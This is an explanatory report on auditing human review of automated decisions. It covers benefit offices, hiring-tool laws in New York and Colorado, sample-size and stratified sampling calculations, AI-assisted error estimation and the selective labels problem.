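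An auditor who sits beside reviewers can see what they look at and in what order, but being watched probably makes reviewers more careful. Comparing the logs from before, during and after the visit would show how much. If the typical review took 50 seconds in the weeks before the visit and four minutes during it, that difference is more informative than the observation itself.

The auditor should also test the interface. In the benefit office, that means opening a test case, counting the steps needed to find the two conflicting income figures, changing "refuse" to "pay" and following the change through to the payment system. If a nightly update undid the override, it would still look fine on the reviewer's screen. The EDPS also wants auditors to look for alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because they see so many, and to check whether training encourages critical thinking.

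### Findings, publication and the next audit

A finding should connect a failure to its cause. For example, an auditor might report that officials confirmed 60 of 80 wrong refusals. The office can act on this once the auditor adds that in 52 of the 60 cases the official never opened the employer's wage record, which takes three clicks to reach.

Investigators took this approach after an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to the EDPS, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver was distracted, but also that Uber's design had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. If the investigators had examined only the driver, Uber could have replaced her and left the next driver in the same position.

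Publishing an audit lets outsiders judge it. Laux's transparency principle, as the EDPS presents it, includes sharing the results of tests of human oversight and disclosing whether the overseers rely on AI. A published report should also give the audit's scope, the auditor's fee and other ties to the organisation, the number of cases used to calculate each rate, and any requests for data or interviews that the organisation refused. The organisation can reasonably withhold personal data and details that would help someone cheat the system.

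The next audit should be scheduled in advance, but brought forward if there are changes such as a new version of the system (even a more accurate one), a redesigned screen or a sharp rise in caseload.

### Two cases of limited access

The figure of 95% agreement between Spanish police officers and VioGén comes from an external audit published in 2022 by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit. Eticas worked without the interior ministry's internal data and relied on public information and interviews, including with women whose risk the police had assessed.

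Officers enter answers to a questionnaire, and VioGén calculates a risk level, which they can raise but not lower. The 95% therefore combines cases in which officers had different choices. They cannot change the highest level at all. If they fail to raise the lowest level, a woman may be left without protection. An auditor with the full log would calculate the share of levels raised for each starting level, then check what happened to the women whose level stayed low. The auditor would also need the log of changes to the answers.

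Drouen and colleagues held group interviews at eleven Dutch public bodies with staff who develop, introduce and use risk-selection tools, but did not examine the tools in operation. Based on the bodies' own descriptions, the researchers concluded that the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply. Many of the bodies maintained that a tool's selection of a file did not affect how an official then assessed it.

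The claim that the tool's choice of a file has no influence on the official's assessment needs testing, given the evidence on automation bias. One body mixes in files chosen at random because, it says, staff who see only files chosen for high risk may come to believe that people in general break the rules. An auditor could test the claim by hiding from officials, in a random half of cases, that the tool had chosen the file. If the claim is true, officials should find problems about equally often in both halves.

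All the bodies interviewed periodically checked their tools in some way, from running technical tests to asking whether a tool was still needed. Most did not explicitly check for discrimination, and the researchers could not establish whether the tools rested on validated statistics. The researchers treat their survey results as indicative because only 36 bodies completed the full questionnaire.

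### An audit without the reviewers: New York City's hiring law

Even with good access, an auditor will learn nothing about reviewers if the law asks only about software. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

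impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the tool recommends 400 of the men and 300 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Recruiters then reject a tenth of the recommended men and a third of the recommended women, leaving 360 men and 200 women. The ratio after human review is about 0.56, but the published figure is still 0.75. The law does not require the auditor to examine how recruiters use the tool's results, how long they take or whether they can disagree with the tool.

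The law also applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions themselves can therefore decide that it needs no audit, and nobody routinely checks whether the employer is right.

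In a December 2025 audit of the law's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential cases. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more published audits, but they would still cover only the tools.

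### Evidence that a person really decided

The UK and Colorado ask organisations for evidence about the reviewers. The ICO warns that a review may not be meaningful if reviewers show automation bias or cannot interpret the system's output. Its toolkit sets out expectations that an auditor can check.

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. California's rules on such technology start the same day, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*, stresses that the two states use very different thresholds for what they cover. Colorado's law applies where a system's output materially influences an important decision about a person, so a company could try to avoid the law by saying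 that a human made the decision.

The rules that the Attorney General adopted on 19 November 2026 make this harder. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, an article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If a tool produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations treat a system as automated if its operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

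| Subject | ICO toolkit | Colorado's adopted rules | How an auditor could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Reviewers challenge outputs using their own knowledge and experience | Independent review of substantial information besides the output | Check which documents the reviewer opened |
| Time | A manageable caseload and enough resources | The time reasonably necessary | Compare review times with the time needed to read the file |
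| Authority | Independence, and influence on senior decisions | Authority to conduct one's own review | Find out what happened after past overrides |
| Expertise | Suitable qualifications and adequate training | Expertise in the subject | Give the reviewer cases with known answers |
| Disagreement | A log of overrides with reasons | Decisions that were not consistent with the output | Re-examine the overrides to see whether they were right |

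In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply picks whoever the tool ranked first and considers no other information.

Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected to the October draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. He wanted the presumption narrowed to match the wording of the law, and at least twelve months to comply after publication of the final rules. He also complained that the state had not estimated the cost to businesses. There is a cost, because an employer may have to document its reviews even where the score made no difference. The argument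 for the presumption is that only the employer has the evidence, since a rejected applicant cannot know how long a recruiter spent on the application.

Disagreement is the easiest kind of evidence in the rules to misuse. An employer could tell recruiters to reject the tool's advice now and then to build up a record of apparently independent decisions. Team B, whose overrides were no better than random, would have plenty of this evidence. Overrides are good evidence of real review only if someone has checked that they were mostly right.

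A successful rebuttal also reduces applicants' rights. Where the law covers a tool, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation of its role within 30 days and can ask for a human review, which the employer must complete within 45 days and without help from AI. These duties no longer apply if the employer proves that the tool had no material influence. Better records of human review may therefore reduce what a candidate is entitled to learn about the score the recruiter saw.

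None of this has been tested in practice. Staney notes that the rules were adopted but not yet final in early December 2026, that only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and that companies have 60 days to correct violations. A court has also put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

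## Choosing which decisions to sample and how many

To calculate a detection rate, someone has to review the files to find which of the system's outputs were wrong. Few offices can do this for every case, so they check a sample and estimate the rate from it.

US unemployment insurance has a long-running programme of this kind. Each state draws random samples of benefit payments and refusals every week, and trained investigators reconstruct each sampled claim, according to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. The programme predates modern AI, but an office that checks AI decisions faces the same choices about what to sample.

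### Which decisions belong in the population

The population is the full set of decisions the office wants to draw a conclusion about, such as all the income-support decisions it made in March. Different parts of the population contain different errors.

| System's output | Possible error if the reviewer accepted it | Possible error if the reviewer overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Someone receives money without being entitled to it | The reviewer turned away someone who was entitled |
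| Refuse | Someone who was entitled goes without | The reviewer paid someone who was not entitled |

The EDPS checklist asks organisations to record and analyse every override. This is usually practical because there are few overrides, but the office still has to sample accepted outputs to find the errors that reviewers missed. The sample also needs to include both approvals and refusals. People seldom complain about a payment they should not have received, and an office worried about fraud may never look for people it wrongly turned away. The US programme has results on payments going back to 1988 but did not start investigating refusals until August 2001, so for 13 years it could not estimate how many people the states had wrongly refused.

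### One decision, one person or one chain of actions

The office also has to decide what counts as one item in the sample. A single decision is the simplest unit and works well for estimating how often decisions are wrong.

Sampling payments can mislead an office that wants to know about people. The US programme samples weekly payments, so someone who received benefits for 20 weeks is ten times as likely to appear in the sample as someone who received them for two. If the two groups were equal in size, about 91% of the sampled payments would belong to the 20-week group. The US Department of Labor warns that estimates of claimants' characteristics can be biased for this reason unless analysts weight the sample. In this example, a payment to a 20-week claimant should count one-tenth as much as a payment to a two-week claimant.

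One person's whole history is a better unit to sample than a single decision when harm builds up over several decisions. Suppose an office stops a woman's benefit three times in a year and restores it each time after she sends in the same document. A checker who sees only one of those decisions may find it reasonable. The US programme would probably miss the pattern, because it does not follow a claimant's benefits after the sampled week. When it checks a refusal, it also considers only the reason the state gave.

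For an AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions using other software, the most useful unit to sample is the whole chain of actions from the instruction to the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) points out that overseers have to assess an agent's actions as well as its outputs. An agent in the benefit office might read the form, fetch the wage records, email the employer, calculate the entitlement and draft the letter. If it fetched another person's wage record but happened to arrive at the right amount, a checker who read only the letter would miss the error.

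The error rate per action can be far lower than the error rate per chain. If an agent takes 30 actions in each case, and each action has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 26% of chains contain at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰). Some of those errors will not affect the result, but an office that reported only the 1% would make the agent look much safer than it is. In practice, errors tend to cluster, because an agent that opens the wrong file will go on to use the wrong figures. Checking all 3,000 actions in 100 chains therefore gives less information than checking one action in each of 3,000 cases.

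The person overseeing an agent may step in at several points. Dhanorkar and her co-authors interviewed 17 experienced software developers, who set limits before starting an agent, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. Some of them took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A sampled chain should therefore include the permissions the person gave, the plan they approved and any action they stopped. The study was exploratory, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so officials in a benefit office may behave differently. A person should check every action that the office cannot undo, such as deleting a record, instead of only a sample, and preferably before the agent acts.

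### Why 10% is a poor rule

The 10% sample that the EDPS checklist gives as an example can be far too small for a small team. A team that makes 200 decisions would check 20 of them. If all 20 were right, as many as 26 of the 200, or 13%, could still be wrong, because a random sample of 20 would miss all 26 about one time in twenty.

For a large agency, a 10% sample is usually far too big. If the agency makes a million decisions, it would have to check 100,000 cases. At 20 minutes each, that would take more than 33,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 20 people. The agency could then estimate an error rate of 5% to within about 0.13 percentage points, which is more precision than most questions need.

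Precision depends mainly on how many cases the office checks, and the share of all cases checked hardly matters unless it is large. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), an issue brief from the National Employment Law Project, gives US figures for 2023 on "monetary" denials, in which a state refuses benefits because the worker earned too little or worked too few hours. California sampled 134 of about 157,000 such denials (less than 0.1%), and Georgia sampled 146 of about 14,000 (1%). Ignoring the effect of weighting, the margin of error is about seven or eight percentage points in both states.

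### How many cases to check

Under the ICO toolkit, organisations should document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerable error. The target and tolerance should come first, because the sample size depends on them.

Sometimes an office only wants to know whether a certain kind of error happens at all. If a share r of decisions is wrong, one random case is right with probability 1−r, and n random cases are all right with probability (1−r)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the number of cases that an office must check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error:

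n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong decision, an auditor needs to check a random sample of 59 cases if 5% of decisions are wrong, 299 if 1% are wrong and 2,995 if 0.1% are wrong. These figures assume that the sample comes from a large population of decisions and that the auditor recognises every error in it.

When a sample contains no errors, the same calculation can be reversed to find how high the true error rate could still be. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, the upper limit is about 3/n with 95% confidence, where n is the sample size. After 300 decisions without an error, the error rate could still be 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who had not yet had a certain complication and might think they never would. The rule is for samples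 of more than 30. For 20 cases it gives 15%, a little above the 13% in the small-team example.

More often, an office wants to estimate the error rate. The usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × r(1−r) / e²

Here r is a rough guess at the error rate, and e is the margin of error the office will accept. If the office drew many samples of this size, about 95% of the estimates would fall within that margin of the true rate. Estimating a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes 1,825 cases. Halving the margin to half a point takes four times as many, about 7,300.

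When the sample is a large part of the population, the office can reduce n by dividing it by 1 + (n−1)/N, where N is the number of decisions in the population. The table compares the results with a 10% sample.

| Decisions in the population | 10% sample | Cases needed to estimate a 5% error rate to within one point |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 181 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 955 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,544 |
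| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,793 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,822 |

The small team would have to check nearly everything to reach this precision, and it may sensibly settle for less.

The formula relies on a guess at the error rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound that holds whatever the true rate is. For a simple random sample, the bound becomes n = ln(2/0.05) / (2e²), which gives 18,445 cases for a margin of one point. This is ten times as many as the formula gives, so the bound is probably worth using only when a wrong guess would have very serious consequences. Checking a small pilot sample and basing the guess on the result takes less work.

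Estimating how often reviewers catch wrong outputs takes a larger sample than estimating how often decisions are wrong, because only wrong outputs count towards the detection rate. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases, a random sample of 1,825 would contain about 91 wrong outputs. A detection rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The office would need about 323 wrong outputs, and so about 6,460 cases, to reduce that margin to five points.

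### Separate samples for different groups

A simple random sample gives every decision the same chance of selection, so it contains few cases of any rare kind. In a stratified sample, the office divides the decisions into groups and draws a random sample from each, but it can then no longer simply add up the results.

Suppose an office made 100,000 decisions, of which 90,000 were approvals and 10,000 refusals. It checks 500 of each.

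| | Approvals | Refusals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cases checked | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions in the sample | 5 (1%) | 60 (12%) | 65 |
| Decisions that each checked case represents | 180 | 20 | – |
| Estimated wrong decisions in the population | 900 | 1,200 | 2,100 |

Pooling the two samples gives 65 errors in 1,000 cases, or 6.5%. This is three times too high, because refusals make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the decisions. To correct it, the office multiplies each group's error rate by the group's share of the population:

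overall error rate = (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 12%) = 2.1%

The margin of error for the overall rate is about 0.8 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 1,000. But a simple random sample would contain only about 100 refusals, so the margin for the error rate among refusals would be more than six points, compared with less than three with 500 refusals.

Equal samples are good for comparing groups, but they can give a poor overall estimate when there are several groups of very different sizes. Choi and colleagues showed this with an AI model's answers to exam questions. They grouped the answers by the model's reported confidence, simulated checking 200 of them against the answer key, and estimated the model's overall accuracy. They repeated this 5,000 times for each sampling design. The estimate was typically off by 4.56 percentage points with equal samples from each group, and by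 2.46 points with samples proportional to group size.

Neyman allocation refines this further by taking more cases from groups whose results vary more. It would split the benefit office's 1,000 checks into about 734 approvals and 266 refusals, but reduce the margin for the overall rate only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.76 points. The office would also have to estimate each group's error rate before checking starts. In the exam experiment, even a perfect version had a typical error of 2.41 points, hardly better than proportional samples. An office that wants one overall figure can therefore usually keep to proportional samples, and add cases for any group that needs its own reliable figure.

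The US programme requires each state to check at least 360 or 480 payments a year, depending on its workload, and at least 150 denials of each of three types: monetary denials, denials based on how the job ended, and denials for other reasons, such as not looking for work. O'Rourke reports that between 9% and 19% of all denials over the past ten years were improper.

Even a sample of 150 cases can contain very small subgroups. In California, 25.58% of monetary denials were improper, more than twice the national rate. The state's denials fall into three groups, according to whether the agency had reconsidered the claim and which period of earnings it had used.

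| California's monetary denials, 2023 | Cases checked | Share of such denials | Improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reconsidered | 95 | 72.15% | 1.72% |
| Reconsidered, same period of earnings | 27 | 18.98% | 90.40% |
| Reconsidered, alternative or extended period | 12 | 8.86% | 81.01% |

Multiplying each group's rate by its share and adding the results gives the state's overall rate of 25.58%. About 95% of that total comes from the two groups that the agency had reconsidered, and investigators checked only 39 cases from those groups. If ten out of 12 cases are wrong, the true rate for the group could be from about 52% to 98%. In Georgia, the 33.63% rate for one group was based on two cases. A state can use these figures to decide where to look, but it would need a separate, larger sample of reconsidered claims to measure how bad the problem was or whether it was improving.

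A random sample can also include too few people from a small group to estimate that group's error rate precisely. In the earlier example, 1,000 of Team A's 10,000 cases concerned foreign nationals, and 7.5% of those decisions were wrong after review. A random sample of 500 cases would include about 50 foreign nationals and perhaps four wrong decisions about them. Four errors in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. If the office drew 400 cases from the foreign nationals alone, the margin of error would be about two percentage points.

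An annual sample also includes few decisions from any short period. A US state that checks 150 refusals of each type a year checks about 12 a month. If faulty software were in use for about a month, the sample would have a 95% chance of including an affected refusal only if the fault had affected at least 22% of that month's refusals. An office that has just changed its system should therefore take a larger sample for the first few weeks.

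### Checking risky cases more often

Checkers find more errors if they look where errors are likely. The EDPS wants sampling rates to rise for high-risk cases and those in which the system has low confidence. Choi and colleagues found that these confidence scores are often inaccurate, but checkers can still use them to group cases, because each group's error rate is estimated from the checked cases, not the scores. Poor grouping makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

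Sampling mostly high-risk decisions finds more errors but can make the estimate of the overall error rate less precise. Suppose a risk score flags 5,000 of 100,000 decisions, and 20% of these are wrong, compared with 1% of the other 95,000. If the office checks 800 flagged cases and 200 others, it finds about 162 errors, whereas a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20. The error rate in the combined sample is 16.2%, but weighting each group by its share of all decisions gives the true rate of 1.95%. The margin of error is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a simple random sample, because only 200 cases represent 95% of the decisions.

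An office can also use importance sampling, which gives each case its own chance of selection based on its risk score. Each checked case is then weighted by one divided by that chance, so a case with a one in ten chance counts as ten cases. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, developed a version for systems that rarely make mistakes. One of their six datasets came from a commercial system that was wrong in 0.44% of 342,035 cases, so 500 random checks would find only about two errors.

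The method first divides the cases into groups, then uses importance sampling to favour risky cases within each group. For a system that read handwritten digits, the average squared error of an estimate from 100 checks was about one-ninth of that from simple random sampling. Gains elsewhere were smaller. On a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than simple random sampling because the risk score was a poor guide, but adding the groups made it do better. On another dataset of digits, adding the groups made the estimate worse than importance sampling alone.

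A single unexpected error can also distort such an estimate. If a wrong decision had a one in 1,000 chance of selection and is sampled, it counts as 1,000 errors. An office can limit this effect by setting a minimum chance of selection for every case. That minimum must be above zero, because weighting can't correct for cases that the office could not have selected.

For the same reason, some checks must always be random. In the example with 5,000 risky decisions, 950 of the 1,950 errors were among cases that the score treated as safe. If the office checked only the risky cases, it would never find those errors. If it then used the errors it did find to improve the score, the score would become better at finding the same kinds of error.

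Random cases also provide a baseline. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department compares staff decisions on flagged requests with those on a stratified random sample, and in 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. Without the random sample, the department would know how much fraud it had found among flagged requests, but not whether the model had helped to find it.

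The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* adds that the model referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review. Staff will record more errors in a group they check more often, whether or not that group makes more errors. Random checks within each group are needed to show whether it does.

Checkers should select files at random after the reviewer has decided, and reviewers should not be able to predict which ones. If reviewers know that checkers always take the first 50 files on a Monday, they will take unusual care with those files. Checkers also should not replace a difficult file with an easier one. The US investigators completed 97.8% of their payment cases in the 2024 reporting year, so missing files could not have distorted the results much. An office that leaves a fifth of its sample incomplete should publish that figure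 next to the error rate.

### Correcting an AI checker with human checks

An AI model could examine all 100,000 decisions and flag those that look wrong. Its count would contain its own mistakes, however, and examining more cases would not remove them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to use such a model without having to trust it. People check a random sample of the same cases, and the office uses the difference between their results and the AI's to correct the AI's total:

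estimate = AI's rate for all cases + (human rate in the sample − AI's rate in the sample)

Suppose the AI flags 8.0% of all decisions. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 84 cases, or 8.4%, while human checkers find 53 wrong decisions, or 5.3%. The AI's rate in the sample is 3.1 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 8.0 − 3.1, or 4.9%. This is lower than the human figure of 5.3% because the sample contained a slightly larger share of flagged cases than the full set of decisions.

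How much the AI helps depends on how well its flags match the real errors. In this example, the AI flagged 84 decisions, including 45 of the 53 wrong ones, but this reduces the margin of error only from 1.4 points to 1.3. If its 84 flags had included only ten of the 53, the margin would have grown to 2.1 points, and the office would have done better to ignore the flags.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the AI's results a weight, λ, which depends on how useful they are:

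estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (AI's rate for all cases − AI's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 means the office relies on the human checks alone. The best λ in the example is about 0.53.

| Method | Estimated error rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all 100,000 cases | 8.0% | Unknown, because its mistakes may all lean one way |
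| Human checks alone, 1,000 cases | 5.3% | 1.4 points |
| Original correction | 4.9% | 1.3 points |
| Weighted correction | 5.1% | 1.1 points |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that using the AI's results reduces the number of human checks needed by a fraction roughly equal to R², the square of the correlation between those results and the truth. Here R² is about 0.43, so about 570 human checks with the AI's help would give the same precision as 1,000 without it.

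The human-checked cases must be a random sample of the population, or the correction will be wrong for the rest of it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the AI's results must be independent of the data used for the correction. If the office trained or adjusted its AI checker on the 1,000 human-checked cases, the checker would look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere, and the correction would be too small.

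Correcting an AI's count using a human-checked sample can change it a lot. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used an AI pipeline to label 19,405 publications and find uses of legally regulated data. After a human reviewer checked 1,000 of them without seeing the AI's labels, the researchers multiplied the AI's main count by about 0.415, which reduced it by more than half.

Choi and colleagues are less optimistic that AI judges can reduce the number of human checks. They had eight AI models judge one another's exam answers, which made 56 pairs of a judge and a model being judged. They calculated how many human checks it would take to measure each judge's error rates and correct for them. This took fewer human checks than a simple random sample in only six of the 56 pairs on text questions, and in none on questions with images. One judge that was right 84% of the time would still have required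 about four times as many human checks as using no AI.

A checker can be right most of the time without being good at spotting errors. In an office where 2.1% of decisions are wrong, an AI checker that never flagged anything would be right 97.9% of the time. Before relying on an AI checker, an office should therefore measure its detection rate and false alarms, as it would for a human reviewer.

Choi and colleagues tested a different correction from the weighted one. The weighted correction can fall back on the human checks when the AI is poor, but they cite studies in which estimating the weight from only a few human checks added considerable uncertainty. An office with a few dozen human checks is probably better off using those alone. An office with a thousand or more can try the weighted method with little downside.

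### People outside the sample

The EDPS objects that sampling comes too late to prevent harm, and that errors in cases outside the sample may go unnoticed, leaving the people affected with no immediate remedy. In the office with 2,100 wrong decisions, the sample of 1,000 contained 65 of them. The other 2,035 stand unless someone appeals or the office reopens similar cases. A 10% sample would have found about 210 errors and left about 1,890.

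These objections are most serious where sampling replaces individual review. If a reviewer has already considered every case, the sample is an additional check. But a low error rate in a sample may not justify ending the review of every case, because an overall rate of 2.1% can hide a rate of 12% among refusals.

The EDPS also calls for openness about sampling methods, to maintain public trust. An office can publish its groups, sample sizes and weights without telling reviewers which cases it will choose. It can use the results to decide where people should step in earlier. In this example, a second review of every refusal before it took effect would cover only a tenth of the decisions but could prevent up to 1,200 of the 2,100 errors.

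## Re-examining the sampled decisions

A sample gives a reliable error rate only if the checkers can tell which decisions in it were wrong. They need a standard of correctness to do this, and the office should write it down before they open the first file. Otherwise each checker will apply a different one.

### What counts as a right decision

There are four common standards, and they suit different kinds of decision.

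| Standard | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A later outcome | Predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay | The outcome may come late or never, and luck affects single cases |
| The legal rule | Decisions with fixed conditions, such as entitlement to a benefit | Rules contain open terms, such as "reasonable" |
| A second expert | Judgement calls with modest stakes, such as shortlisting for interviews | The second expert may be the one who is wrong |
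| A panel | Serious or contested judgements, such as the choice of a medical treatment | It costs several times as much, and members may share a blind spot |

A later outcome is weak evidence of whether a single decision was right, even though it looks like the most objective standard. A bank that lends to people with a 5% risk of default expects one in twenty of them to default, so those defaults do not show that it was wrong to lend. The bank can use outcomes to test its decisions in bulk, for instance by checking whether about 5% of that group default.

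The legal rule is the natural standard for the benefit office, but the office still has to decide which evidence counts. The official's refusal of the man whose employer had misreported his wages may have been defensible given the evidence in the file, but it was wrong given his actual wages. Checkers should record both judgements, because the first shows whether the official made a mistake and the second shows whether the man lost money he was owed.

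*Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report on US federal agencies, discusses a version of the legal standard in which checkers predict whether an appeal court would overturn the decision. Officials can respect this standard because it comes from outside the office, and checkers can apply it to approvals, which recipients have no reason to appeal. But courts may defer to officials on questions of fact, so a decision based on a factual mistake could pass.

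An official can also reach the right result for a bad reason, such as misreading a form from someone who was over the income limit anyway. The same mistake could cause harm in another case. Ho and colleagues therefore want checks to cover the reasoning and the earlier steps, including how thoroughly the official gathered evidence.

When a decision rests on judgement, two competent experts may disagree without either being clearly wrong. Ho and colleagues cite a US hearing office in which one judge granted 89% of disability claims and another granted 19%, although both handled claims from the same population. The gap does not show which judge was right. Checkers who fault every decision they would not have made themselves replace the official's judgement with their own, but they will pass many poor decisions if they fault only those that no competent official could have made.

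One way round this is to let checkers mark each decision right, wrong or debatable. If they find 20 wrong and 35 debatable decisions in 500 files, the office can report an error rate of between 4% and 11%. When many of the debatable decisions depend on the same point, the rule is probably unclear, and the office should clarify it before blaming anyone for misapplying it.

### Two checkers working blind

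A checker who knows that the system and an official both refused an application already has a reason to think the refusal was right. Someone else should therefore prepare the files, removing the system's output, the official's decision and anything that reveals them, such as the refusal letter. The same problem arose in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend films, businesses and products. People labelled items on a form that displayed an AI judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls labellers towards the judge.

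Checkers cannot assess an official's reasons without reading them, so they should work in two stages. They first decide the case blind and record their answer, then read the official's reasons. Two checkers should do this separately, following the same written procedure. If that is too expensive for the whole sample, the second checker can review a random part of it.

Suppose two checkers examine the same 200 files.

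| | Checker B: right | Checker B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A: right | 170 | 8 | 178 |
| Checker A: wrong | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 182 files, or 91%. But A passes 89% of files and B passes 90%, so by chance alone they would both pass about 80.1% and both fault about 1.1%, which makes 81.2%. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance used earlier for reviewers, is therefore:

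κ = (0.91 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 0.52

That is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Between them, the checkers faulted 30 files, but both faulted only 12 of these. With a single checker, the office would have reported an error rate of 10% or 11% without learning how much of it a second checker would dispute.

The disputed files are worth comparing to see what they have in common. If 12 of the 18 were disputed over whether a payslip received after the deadline counts, the office could settle that question. If the checkers then agreed to pass all 12, kappa would rise to about 0.78.

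The EDPS checklist calls for a documented tie-breaker when people overseeing a system disagree, and the same arrangement works for checkers. Two checkers who disagree can discuss the file, then pass it to a third if they still disagree. The office should calculate kappa from their verdicts before the discussion. The third checker should also see some files on which the first two agreed, because two people can make the same mistake.

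For each wrong decision, the checkers then record the kind of error, such as "refused someone who was entitled", separately from its causes. The form needs room for more than one cause. In the man's case, one cause was the employer's mistake over the month, another was that the system treated the employer's figure as fact, and a third may have been that the official never opened the wage record.

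### When the outcome never appears

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome needed to judge it. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing and content moderation.

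Suppose a bank approves 700 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 70 of those approved default. For simplicity, every default counts as a wrong approval. The bank made 70 wrong decisions if all 300 refused applicants would also have defaulted, and 370 if all of them would have repaid. Its error rate is therefore between 7% and 37%, and the bank cannot narrow that range from its own records without further assumptions.

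The bank might try to fill the gap with approved applicants who look similar on paper. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that this can fail because past decisions may depend on unrecorded facts that also affect the outcome. If a loan officer refused people who said they were about to lose their jobs, comparing them with approved applicants on the same income would make them look safer than they were. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single estimate, instead of a range, only under two assumptions. Among people with the same recorded facts, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. A bank that always refuses people without a fixed address violates the second assumption.

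The most direct remedy is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. If the bank lends to 50 of the 300 and 20 repay, it can estimate that about 120 of the refusals were wrong. Its estimated overall error rate is then about 19%, with a range of roughly 15% to 23% because the sample is small. The test leaves the bank with 30 bad loans, and in some fields the equivalent harm would be unacceptable. A parole board, for example, can hardly release prisoners at random to see who reoffends.

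A cheaper remedy compares decision-makers who differ in leniency. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits it to two 2017 papers, by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants at random. The lenient officer approves 900, of whom 130 default, and the strict one approves 700, of whom 70 default. If the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict one did, the 200 extra approvals produced 60 extra defaults, so about 70% of the people whom only the strict officer would refuse repay. This method requires no new bad loans, but cases must be allocated close to randomly, and it gives no information about the 100 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused.

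The method in the 2018 paper takes the opposite approach, learning from cases on which experts consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this in simulations where, as with calls to child maltreatment hotlines, an outcome is known only if a worker passes the case on. Combining the known outcomes with the experts' consistent judgements gave the best predictions in every simulation except the one that represented the method's known failure. Using this method to check decisions is risky because experts who share a prejudice also agree with one another.

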